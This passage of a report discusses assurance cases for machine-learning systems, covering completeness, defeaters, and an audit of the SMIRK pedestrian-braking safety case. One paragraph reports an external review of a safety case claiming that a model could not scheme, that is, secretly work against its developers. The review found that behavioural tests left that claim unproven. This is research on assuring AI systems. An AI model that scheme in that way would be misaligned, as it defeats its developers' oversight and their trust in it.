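Another objection is that subclaims strong enough to guarantee the conclusion may have poor evidence, and that weaker subclaims with good evidence might be more honest. Rushby answers that neither option is satisfactory and that a team in this position should change the design. The detector's team could switch off the braking function on wet nights. The set S would then shrink to the three tested conditions, the parts would cover it, and the 3.9% would become a legitimate overall figure. But the team would have to show that the car can recognise a wet night.

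Lee and colleagues think that safety cases for AI need to combine deductive, inductive, statistical, analogical and abductive reasoning (reasoning to the best explanation). Assurance 2.0 can accommodate some of this. For example, a statistician can do a calculation outside the argument, and the author can include the result as a claim, with a side claim that the method applies. Analogies are harder to accommodate. An author who argues that a detector is safe because a similar one worked well in another car needs the side claim that the two are alike in every respect that matters, and will rarely have good evidence for it. This could be a reason to allow inductive steps or to distrust analogies, depending on how much other support the safety case has.

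In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby proposes that all uncertainty should be confined to the assessment of evidence. Reviewers accept a claim once its evidence passes some threshold, and the argument from there upwards is ordinary deduction. Quantifying the remaining doubt is a separate problem. For a machine-learning component, such an argument relies heavily on side claims about coverage and representative data, for which decisive evidence is scarce.

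### Graydon's challenge to formal arguments

Assurance 2.0 and the Lean work require different degrees of formality. Graydon distinguishes three things people mean by a formal argument: strict rules for the notation, symbols in place of ordinary language, and deductive reasoning. The Lean arguments are formal in all three ways. An Assurance 2.0 argument is deductive, but its claims are in ordinary language and people judge whether each step follows.

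Graydon mainly criticises the use of symbols and proof checkers. He gives a toy program in the logic language Prolog, with the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. Prolog concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The reasoning is valid in form, but "bank" has two meanings, and no proof checker can detect that. The same problem could occur in an argument about a pedestrian detector if the people who labelled the test images counted only people on foot as pedestrians, while the safety requirement also includes wheelchair users.

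He then asks whether real safety cases contain the errors that a proof checker could catch. The best evidence he found was a 2006 study by William Greenwell and colleagues, which identified 45 fallacies of seven kinds in three safety arguments. These included 16 cases of using the wrong reasons, ten of misleading language and five of omitting key evidence. None of the seven kinds was strictly a flaw of logical form, so a tool that checks only form might have found none of the 45. But three arguments are a small sample, and nobody had measured how often reviewers overlook flaws of form.

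Formality also has a drawback, because a safety case has to inform managers, operators and mechanical engineers, many of whom can't read formal logic. If they misunderstand the argument as a result, they could make more dangerous mistakes than the proof checker prevents.

Rushby, a supporter of formal methods, wrote in 2010 that the value of checking a safety argument mechanically depends on whether faulty logic is a real hazard in safety cases, and called for experiments to find out. He suspected it might be, because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs. Murphy and colleagues also support formal methods, but consider fully formalising a safety case neither realistic nor desirable. They aim to formalise only the fragments that already use deductive reasoning, and their tool has a menu intended to let engineers do this without writing Lean.

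Side claims in ordinary language may be more useful than proof checkers against the errors in Greenwell's study. Four of the 45 fallacies were hasty generalisations from some members of a set to all of them, a gap that a covering condition addresses. Two more were arguments that a whole has some property because its parts do, with the missing premise that the parts don't interact in ways that matter. An author who has to write down such a premise may notice that it is false. But an author can also write "the list is complete" without checking, and Graydon points out that a proof checker would accept that too.

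He proposed experiments to settle the matter. In one, some volunteers would review an argument for every kind of fallacy, while others would leave the formal fallacies to a machine. The experimenters would compare the time taken and count the flaws people missed. Other experiments would measure how long it takes to formalise an argument and how well readers from different professions understand the result.

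## What would make a case with machine learning complete?

A case can leave out a hazard even if all its steps are valid. "Complete" can mean finished or missing nothing. Each of these meanings divides into two, and a case can be complete in one of the four senses but not in the others.

| Kind of completeness | Condition | How the pedestrian detector's case could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished branches | Every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another case or an accepted doubt | The false-braking goal has nothing beneath it |
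| Exhaustive lists | The lists of hazards, operating conditions and causes of failure leave nothing out | Nobody thought of a low sun behind the pedestrian |
| Full coverage | There is a claim for every relevant combination of object, property and environment | Wet nights are on the list of conditions, but no claim gives a miss rate for them |
| Answered doubts | The team has refuted every defeater or knowingly accepted it | Nobody has followed up a reviewer's question about leaked test images |

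Full coverage is easy to confuse with exhaustive lists. In a grid with operating conditions as rows and required properties as columns, the case has full coverage if every cell contains a claim. The lists are exhaustive if no necessary row or column is missing, which nobody can tell from the grid alone.

### Checking coverage by program

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Anitha Murugesan and colleagues describe a tool that analyses the meaning of the statements in a case as well as the links between them. They use an example from Michael Holloway, in which Tim, a college student, offers to drive a teenager called Jon to a football game, and an assurance case has to convince Jon's father that Tim is a safe driver. The case's diagram could be well-formed despite several faults. One claim is that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions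 a minor one missing from the official record. Tim's licence is from a different state, and no claim covers the condition of his car.

Their main example is an assurance case for using ArduCopter, an open-source drone, on autonomous surveillance missions. The person writing the case first reduces each statement to an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", the object is the ArduCopter software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the intended environment. A language model can suggest these entries, though Murugesan and colleagues describe its help as limited.

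The tool then translates the case into a logic program, with claims as rules and evidence as facts. For example, the software is fit for purpose if it has three "overarching properties", a side claim about the use of those properties holds, and no defeater counts against the claim. The three properties are intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the software behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything extra in the software does no unacceptable harm).

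A solver called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim from these rules and facts. If it fails, the user can run the negated query, and the solver returns the reasons for the failure, such as an unresolved defeater. Users can also write rules about the meaning of the statements:

- A consistency rule names properties that can't go together, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks".
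- An adequacy rule names all the properties that one object needs for a claim to hold. To show that tests conform to DO-178C, for example, the case must establish that the tests cover the requirements, that the software passes them and that they exercise enough of the code's structure.
- A completeness rule names one property that every object of some type must have.

The completeness rule for ArduCopter required every assessment of the drone to be finished. The solver therefore searched for an assessment that the case did not show to be finished, and found the security assessment.

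In this kind of logic, "not" means that the program can't derive a statement, rather than that the statement is false. The result could mean that a security assessment was still under way or that it had ended without anyone recording it, and a reviewer has to find out which. The opposite error is harder to notice, because the rule would pass if an author marked a careless assessment as finished.

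Murugesan and colleagues judge completeness against a set of objects, properties and environments that the case's writers declare in advance. If nobody declared an assessment of radio interference, for example, the solver cannot detect that it is missing. It would report the missing claim about Tim's car only if someone had already listed the car as an object and written a rule that it must be roadworthy. For the pedestrian detector, such a program could find that wet nights have no miss rate if wet nights were in the declared vocabulary, but it could not find that the vocabulary lacked snow.

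The method is still useful. Writers of large cases forget things they declared, and once someone has written the rules, the program can apply them to every later version. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in avionics and nuclear power, but a count of real gaps found and missed would be stronger evidence.

### Why the lists are harder to close for a learned component

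An argument over the parts of a system can cover all of them, because engineers know what they put into the system. Rushby contrasts this with an argument over hazards, which have no definitive list, so an analyst can always overlook one. Machine learning adds more things that have no definitive list, including the kinds of pedestrian the detector must recognise and the reasons it might fail to recognise them.

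One cause is the lack of a full specification. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) uses "semantic gap" for situations where the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do are absent. The pedestrian detector has this problem even when its task is described in plain English. A definition of "pedestrian" has to settle whether to include someone pushing a bicycle, on a scooter or visible through the windows of a parked bus, and the detector will meet cases that the definition's author did not consider. Engineers can't check that the requirements are complete, because they have no complete statement of the intended behaviour to compare them with.

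*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) attributes the semantic gap to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human driver who sees a ball roll into the road may expect a child to follow it, and nobody had to write that expectation down as a requirement while people did all the driving.

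The environment is also open. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, which it attributes to a triggering condition on the road exposing a latent limitation in the system. Engineers try to find as many triggering conditions as possible and make them safe, so that few remain unknown. Each one they find reduces the number of unknown conditions, but engineers still can't tell from this how many are left.

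The causes of a network's errors are often unknown too. When the fuel software fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code and look for the same mistake elsewhere. When the detector misses a woman in a patterned coat, the engineer can't tell whether the coat, her posture or the hedge behind her was responsible. The team may list many conditions, such as levels of rain and fog, and still omit the features that mislead the network.

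Finally, a list can become incomplete after release. Burton and Herd say this can happen when the environment changes, when engineers adapt the system to new tasks, or when experience in the field reveals new triggering conditions. The environment would change, for example, if electric scooters became common after a detector was trained. Existing methods can also become inadequate as new kinds of system appear. Yu and colleagues think this has happened to both AMLAS and the BIG argument with driving systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

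Adelard's templates show how an author can argue for an exhaustive hazard list despite all this. The hazard analysis template by Bloomfield and colleagues has claims that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the process is appropriate and the people are suitably qualified. Its claims about the results include that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. The claims about criteria, process and people are much easier to support, because a team can produce its procedures and its members' records of experience but can't list the scenarios it failed to think of.

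### The assurance gap

Burton and Herd express the safety of a learned component as a contract. Let M be the model and i an input. A(i) means that the input fits the assumptions about the operating conditions, and G(i, M(i)) means that the model's output for that input meets the safety requirement, for example that it locates an object to within 20 centimetres. The contract is

for all i, if A(i) then G(i, M(i))

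No realistic model will satisfy this for every input. In practice, the probability of G given A must meet an acceptance criterion when inputs occur as often as they do in real use. The team can't calculate this probability because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so it estimates a failure rate from a finite sample, usually counting every input equally. It may also have to replace G with a property it can measure, such as robustness to noise, on the hypothesis that this property is related to safety.

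Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap. More testing closes only part of it. If the team tests on 30,000 images of the same streets instead of 3,000, its estimate becomes more precise, but it learns nothing about other streets. Burton and Herd classify uncertainty using a four-level scale by the economist Sheila Dow. The lower two levels cover random variation and the statistical confidence of a measurement. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete enough for the judgement, and the fourth whether anyone knows the structure that produces the outcomes. The assurance gap is especially sensitive to the upper two levels, where reliable numbers are hard to obtain and engineers must rely more on qualitative judgement.

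They apply the scale to a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and find these weaknesses among others:

| Claim | Weakness | Suggested improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The team has defined the range of inputs well enough | People don't fully understand what constitutes a pedestrian, so the definition is only qualitative | Detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations |
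| The requirements for the model are complete | The measured properties may not reflect the faults that cause harm | Analyse safety systematically, starting from the model's measured performance |
| A check for unfamiliar inputs makes up for the model's remaining errors | "Unfamiliar" is hard to define, and such inputs are rare | Run dedicated tests, including synthetic data; test experimentally whether unfamiliar inputs cause the errors |

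The last row depends on the first. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could catch conditions missing from the list, but engineers can't say what is unfamiliar without a good account of what is familiar. Gaps in their knowledge therefore weaken both the list and the monitor.

A team can avoid having to define a person by building a detector for all obstacles. A car that brakes for anything solid in its path doesn't have to recognise that a figure in a carnival costume is human. But it may also brake for a cardboard box, and if it can't tell a person from a bollard, it may be worse at predicting where an obstacle will go next. The team makes completeness easier to achieve by giving up some of the detector's intended function.

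Burton and Herd recommend restricting the conditions in which a learned component is used and repeating the assurance work in two loops. In the inner loop, the team collects data, trains and tests the model, and analyses the causes of its errors until there is enough evidence for the argument. The outer loop begins after release. If observations confirm the team's assumptions, the team can go through the argument again and then relax the restrictions. If observations contradict the assumptions, the team may have to tighten the restrictions or withdraw the system until it has a new argument. On this account, a case is complete only for a particular release under particular restrictions.

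### Causal models

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for extensions to conventional safety methods that would bring the integrity of AI systems closer to that of conventional ones. They expect a combination of extensions to "go some way" towards reducing the gaps, but not to close them. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Jie Zou and colleagues, from the same circle, propose that engineers build an explicit, machine-checkable model of the conditions, in the environment and inside the system, under which the system operates safely. Engineers would use this model, which combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links, to trace hazards and to derive and refine safety requirements.

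Causal links can help a team find conditions missing from a list that is meant to be exhaustive. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses many people on wet nights. A table of test results records only the miss rate. A causal model might have arrows from rain to a shiny road surface, from darkness to the use of headlights, and from the shiny surface and the headlights to glare in the camera. An engineer looking at this model could ask what else makes a road surface shiny, and think of the steel plates that cover roadworks. The team can then add dry nights with steel plates to its list and test them.

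The engineer could still leave a cause out of the model, just as the ArduCopter case could leave an object out of its vocabulary. The arrows may also be wrong, since a network can react to a feature that no human would associate with glare. Zou and other researchers at the University of York raise the related question of whether an AI system's internal model of the world, where the system relies on one, can represent the assumptions, causal relationships and operating limits on which the safety claims depend.

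### Indefeasibility and the search for defeaters

Because nobody can show that a case leaves nothing out, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on indefeasibility, the requirement that no credible new information would change the decision. Rushby explains the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true only by luck, even though she has a reason for it. If this were an assurance case, a reviewer would object that she had not considered a faulty clock. Similarly, if the pedestrian detector's test images had leaked from the training data and the detector still worked well on the road, its team would have been lucky.

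To keep track of such objections, Bloomfield and Rushby give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it, even if the defeater is only "I think there is something wrong here". If the team refutes the defeater, the claim returns to its earlier value. If the defeater is correct, the claim usually stays unsupported rather than becoming false. For example, proof that the test images leaked removes the test as evidence that the detector is good, but doesn't show that the detector is bad. Likewise, a parent claim may be true even if one of its subclaims is false.

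If the team confirms a defeater and the flaw is too serious to accept as a residual doubt, the team has to change the case, and perhaps the system. Refuted defeaters can stay in the record so that a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. Software can then find every unanswered doubt, but only among those in the record.

The outcome therefore depends on how hard people search for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, point out that the people judging a case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto recommends that teams document the search as systematically as they document hazards. It also suggests a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe and needs only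 one strong defeater to succeed. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigates whether language models can help people find defeaters.

Counting defeaters is a poor way to measure how thoroughly a team searched for them. John Goodenough and colleagues proposed a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A careless team that found three defeaters and resolved them all would score 3|3. A diligent team with 28|30 might have the safer detector, but its case would be incomplete until it resolved the other two.

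Accepting a doubt also requires analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0*, use the example of a system that tolerates two faults, which its designers have good reason to think is enough for any expected mission. Because more than two faults could still occur, the team should examine how likely that is and how bad the consequences would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and record the decision in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds a category called contextual doubt, which covers external factors beyond the developer's control. For the pedestrian detector, this would include next year's street furniture and clothing fashions. The developer can accept such a doubt but can't remove it before release, so someone has to keep checking the assumption it affects while the system is in use.

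Google DeepMind made a safety case that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports defeaters, or unresolved doubts, that showed the case was incomplete, and concludes that nobody could assess the residual risk or how much confidence the case deserved. One gap was that the tests observed behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked a dangerous internal capability. The reviewers also found weaknesses in the hazard assessment. They applied the standard for a decision to deploy a model, which is stricter than a research exercise would need.

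### Can a case reach completeness or only approach it?

Rushby believes that teams can meet the criterion of indefeasibility in practice, despite the objection that a team can't know whether it has thought of all the "unknown unknowns". He answers that reviewers can judge the side claim that the hazard list is complete from evidence of the method the analysts used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. He sees the criterion's difficulty as an advantage because the team has to argue that it has thought of everything.

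Another criticism is that the search could go on for ever, with reviewers raising one far-fetched worry after another. Rushby expects it to end, because in a good case the team has already considered and recorded the credible objections and can quickly dismiss a newly raised one as already covered or irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe indefeasibility as the "stopping condition" for both development and assessment.

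Rushby also separates two ways evidence can fall short. Testing is always incomplete because it samples only some of the possible inputs, but a team can reduce this "graduated" weakness by testing more. A "noetic" defeater means that something is wrong or missing and the evidence has no value, for example because the team tested a different version of the software. Rushby wants teams to manage graduated defeaters and eliminate noetic ones. For a learned component, the two are hard to tell apart. If the test set contains no snow, one could call that too small a sample, which more testing would fix. But the existing tests may be worthless as evidence about snow, and a team that hasn't thought of snow won't know there is a defeater to eliminate.

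Burton and Herd treat completeness as a goal to approach. They describe safety assurance as mostly inductive, since engineers infer how a system will behave from limited observations. One can question the statistical significance of any probability, and then the knowledge behind any statement about significance. This "uncertainty escalator" could in theory go on forever, so in practice they want engineers to acknowledge the uncertainties, restrict the conditions of use, and keep gathering evidence.

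The sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of system in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby's account of confidence is mainly about conventional systems such as flight control, and it requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Rushby's appeal to past success is also weaker for machine learning, because hazard analysis has a much shorter record with learned perception than with aircraft or reactors.

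Definitions of indefeasibility also vary in strictness. According to the 2020 manifesto, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody knows about, and by that standard no case for a detector on open streets could qualify. Rushby's more realistic version requires only that nobody can imagine new information that would change the decision. An unimaginative team could easily meet that version, so it is useful only if the team is knowledgeable and independent. In the manifesto's example of statistical testing, Bloomfield and Rushby listed two doubts and, unsure whether there were others, added a third entry called "other doubts".

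Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a list leaves out, which suits the view that completeness is a matter of degree. Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 missed pedestrians, engineers sort them by cause, and 30 of the causes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 1.5% of future misses (30/2,000) will have a cause that isn't on the list. A regulator could set a limit on that figure, whereas no one can verify that a list contains every cause. But the estimate assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving, and that engineers can identify the cause of each miss, which is often impossible with a neural network.

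## What happens when the three tests are applied to a real machine-learning component?

SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. A Swedish group of companies and researchers built it and published its code and safety case, so outsiders can compare the argument with the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case, which covers only the machine-learning component and follows the six stages of AMLAS. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator called ESI Pro-SiVIC and uses an off-the-shelf detector of its time, so its results don't show what current detectors can do.

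When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, a program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble its training images. It compresses the contents and tries to reconstruct them, and a large error suggests that they are unfamiliar. SMIRK brakes at full force only if the image passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground. If the anomaly detector rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores that object from then on and leaves the driver in control.

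The operating conditions are narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case.

The simulator's catalogue has eight suitable human figures. The team ran each through the same 616 scenarios, which vary the figure's speed, direction and starting position. It also generated 100 scenarios with cones, spheres and other basic shapes. It then divided the data by figure, training the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes and verifying it on a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

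### Requirements and results

A workshop identified two hazards: SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, or it brakes when no pedestrian is there ("ghost braking"). The team turned these into numerical requirements, several adapted from earlier work by Gauerhof and colleagues on pedestrian crossings. The table gives the results on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
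|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also has to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It has to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

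Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. The audit below is this report's own and compares their published figures with their requirements and argument. Any verdicts they reached are attributed to them by name.

The limit in the last row of the table doesn't match the requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK misses any given pedestrian in at most one frame (20%). At most 1% of sequences may therefore contain two or more misses of the same pedestrian, but Borg and colleagues compare their result with a limit of 3%. One of the two figures may be a mistake. If the 1% limit is right, neither version meets all the requirements, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the detector with the anomaly detector has too many repeated misses.

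The 94.4% figure is too pessimistic because it is a share of all images within 80 metres, including some with no pedestrian. The combination found the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that show one.

### Results by subgroup

Borg and colleagues also broke the results down by group, partly out of concern for fairness. The verification data has only one pedestrian figure of each kind, so every "male pedestrian" is the same construction worker.

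| Group in the verification data | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Running | 58,267 | 716 | 1,882 |
| Walking | 149,617 | 3,538 | 5,134 |
| Partly outside the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets the requirements for them. Of the 4,329 missed images of the child, 4,035 showed the child more than 80 metres away, where a child takes up only a few pixels.

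Close to the car, the construction worker is the bigger problem. Adding the anomaly detector produced 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures followed the same scenarios, so about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres, or about 29,000, should show him. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit, although the overall miss rate was 3.2%.

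A likely reason is that the anomaly detector was trained on three people in ordinary clothes, so it flagged work clothes as anomalous. SMIRK's robustness requirements include identifying pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. SMIRK did brake in the four system tests with the construction worker, so missing a person in some images doesn't always mean failing to detect them at all. But the 7% limit applies to images, and Borg and colleagues don't mention the construction worker in their log of erroneous behaviour.

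### Is the argument well-formed?

The argument has the right overall structure. It has one top claim, that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined operating conditions, and separate branches for development and deployment. No claim supports itself. The faults are smaller, and most of them could be fixed in an afternoon.

The description of the argument uses some labels for two different elements. S2.1 is both the strategy for the safety requirements and the strategy for the data requirements, and C5.1 is both the verification data and the log of erroneous behaviour. A program could find these duplicates. They matter because a reviewer who writes "I doubt S2.1" could mean either strategy.

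A second fault concerns the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data. The solution beneath it is the design of the anomaly detector, which is not evidence that the design works. The solution should be the test report, since the detector rejected every basic shape in the verification data.

The authors describe no evidence for the claim that the component continues to meet its requirements in operation. GSN allows an unsupported claim in a draft if the writer marks it as an undeveloped goal, but not in a finished case.

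Two other claims would pass a structural check despite having little support. The first is that the verification data is sufficient to test what the requirements are meant to achieve, and the second is that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will run. Both cite the verification log, which explains how the team kept testing separate from development, grouped the images and scored the boxes. The log gives a few reasons for the choice of groups, which is some support for the claim about the data, but it gives no argument about the platform.

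### A step about data

One step in the SMIRK safety case goes from the results of the data checks to the claim that the development, internal test and verification data all meet the completeness requirements. The evidence includes charts of distances, positions and box shapes, and a comparison with Swedish accident statistics. For instance, children make up 12.5% of the SMIRK figures and 12% of pedestrians killed in Sweden.

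The step needs the side claim that whatever is true of the whole collection is true of each of its parts, which is false. The data must include all the types of pedestrian in the operating conditions, but the development data has no children or construction workers. The accident comparison also applies to all eight figures together.

The team had a good reason to split the data this way. With so few figures, using the same ones in every part would have meant testing the detector on people it had trained on. But this split means that no single part can be complete, so the team should have applied the completeness requirement only to the whole collection and argued separately that three adults are enough to train on. The detector's results would have supported that argument quite well, since it rarely missed the construction worker, but the anomaly detector's results would not have supported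 it.

The step also needs the side claim that the simulation scripts cover every listed requirement. The data must include pedestrians "from standing still up to running at 15km/h", but the scripts use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so nobody stands still and the fastest runner reaches 14.4 km/h. The authors' evidence for this requirement is the variety of box shapes, which they take as a sign of walking and running. Three of the system tests include a stationary pedestrian, but the data that the claim is about does not. This gap matters because the authors mention that some detection systems have difficulty with stationary pedestrians.

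### A step about verification

Another step goes from "the model passes its tests on the verification data" to "the model satisfies its safety requirements". It needs at least these side claims:

| Side claim | Relevant evidence | Verdict of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The testers were independent of the developers | Engineers from Infotiv led the testing and took no part in developing the model, which Semcon led | Supported |
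| The tests use the same limits as the requirements | 3% in the results, 1% in the requirement | False for repeated misses, unless the requirement is a misprint |
| The requirements hold for each kind of pedestrian | Results by subgroup | False for the construction worker within 50 m |
| The images represent the operating conditions well enough | Scenario scripts and verification log | Weak |
| The test platform represents the platform in use | Verification log | True while both are the simulator; no support otherwise |

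The fourth side claim is weak despite the amount of data. The verification data has 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they show only three figures, so statistical limits that assume independent samples would be far too optimistic. All the figures went through the same 616 scenarios, so every speed, direction and starting position in the verification data is also in the development data. The test therefore measures how well SMIRK recognises new figures in familiar situations, but not how well it performs in new situations. Apart from the new figures, the verification data is no harder than the training data, although AMLAS calls for difficult cases.

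Borg and colleagues rightly tested the complete system as well as single images. They ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values. They report that SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios.

In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second, or almost 58 km/h. She was about a second away at the start, and a second of full braking should reduce the speed by much more than that. In the other collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. A late radar warning could explain the difference. Promptness was measured as the delay between the radar's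 warning and the start of braking. This delay was zero in all 25 tests, but it doesn't include any lateness in the warning itself.

None of this violates SMIRK's top safety requirement, which is to begin braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A system can meet that requirement and still hit someone at almost full speed. To show that meeting the requirement makes the car safe, the argument for the whole car would need a side claim about how much the car slows before impact.

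### Which lists are supposed to leave nothing out?

Borg and colleagues call their safety case complete, and the title of the companion paper, *SMIRK*, by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, includes the phrase "a complete safety case". They mean mainly that it goes through every AMLAS stage and includes all 34 documents the method asks for. The safety case is finished in that sense, apart from the gap about continued operation, but this doesn't show that the lists inside those documents are exhaustive.

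The list of hazards comes from an online workshop with people from every partner organisation. The argument assumes, as AMLAS allows, that the safety requirements derived from this list are correct. Neither hazard covers the case where the car brakes but still hits the pedestrian.

The list of people comes from the simulator's catalogue. Nothing appears in the small simulated world unless a script puts it there, so the team can list everyone SMIRK might meet, which no carmaker can do. Borg and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in the catalogue, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. They present the five basic shapes only as examples of other objects. Elsewhere, they say SMIRK must not brake for animals, but the data contains none.

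The clearest error is in the list of test scenarios. The test plan allows 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, starting point, distance, direction and speeds. The team reduced them to 25 by pairwise testing, which picks a small set of combinations in which every two values occur together at least once. But six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. The construction worker, for example, never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it. Only one of the 25 scenarios has any pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it ended in the collision at 58 km/h.

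The car's speeds don't match the plan either. In about half of the scenarios, the speed in the results is outside the planned range. In the sixth scenario, the car should have driven at 15 to 20 metres per second, but it drove at 3.73. The rows in the results table might be in the wrong order. Until someone checks, it is hard to know which combinations the team tested.

The SMIRK team did better with the list of requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations first read the document separately and then met to compare their findings, a procedure known as a Fagan inspection. The team then used capture–recapture to estimate how many problems remained unfound. Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's problems, so she has probably found about half of all the problems, which would make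 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to spot, so it tends to be too low when some problems are hard for everyone. It is still one of the few places in the safety case where anyone tried to measure what a list leaves out. The inspection also produced the requirements that SMIRK identify pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance.

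### What the authors concede, and who has reused the work

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many limits. They haven't systematically analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. Their negative examples (images without pedestrians) vary little because the simulated scene hardly changes apart from the moving clouds. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every basic shape a simpler one, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests. They also removed most records of which partner contributed what, because companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, and they accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

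RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, says on the project's page that the safety case covers only the new problems that machine learning raises. It assumes the rest of the development follows ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, and gives no assurance about the third-party software the project uses. RISE tells users never to put SMIRK in a real vehicle.

These limits can get lost when others describe the work. AI Sweden, which hosts the images, says on its *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* web page that the argument and its 34 documents are "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. Borg and colleagues claim only that the evidence is sufficient for the restricted conditions.

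Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *PCICF*, but judged that it did not represent city junctions well enough because it never shows more than one pedestrian. They added 104 sequences with up to three people crossing from each side. They then tried to classify crossings in 158 real video clips of Canadian streets by matching them with the simulated ones. For single pedestrians, the match was correct in 85% of left-to-right crossings and 80% of right-to-left crossings. In one failure, the system counted a person printed on the side of a tram as a pedestrian.

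Gu and colleagues didn't test SMIRK's own detector, so their results don't show how often SMIRK would make the same mistake. But a printed person is the kind of object that could cause ghost braking, and none of SMIRK's lists includes it.

### If SMIRK left the simulator

Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, and the AMLAS stages for data and deployment to change most. The verification stage would have to change too. The claim that the test platform represents the real one is trivial while SMIRK runs only in the simulator, but on a road it would become one of the hardest claims in the case to support. Even after a move to another simulator, the claim would have to be argued again. In earlier work, Borg and others ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

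The labels would need new evidence. The simulator tracks which pixels belong to the pedestrian, so the team could largely assume its labels were accurate. On real images, people would have to draw the boxes, and the safety case would have to show how often they make mistakes.

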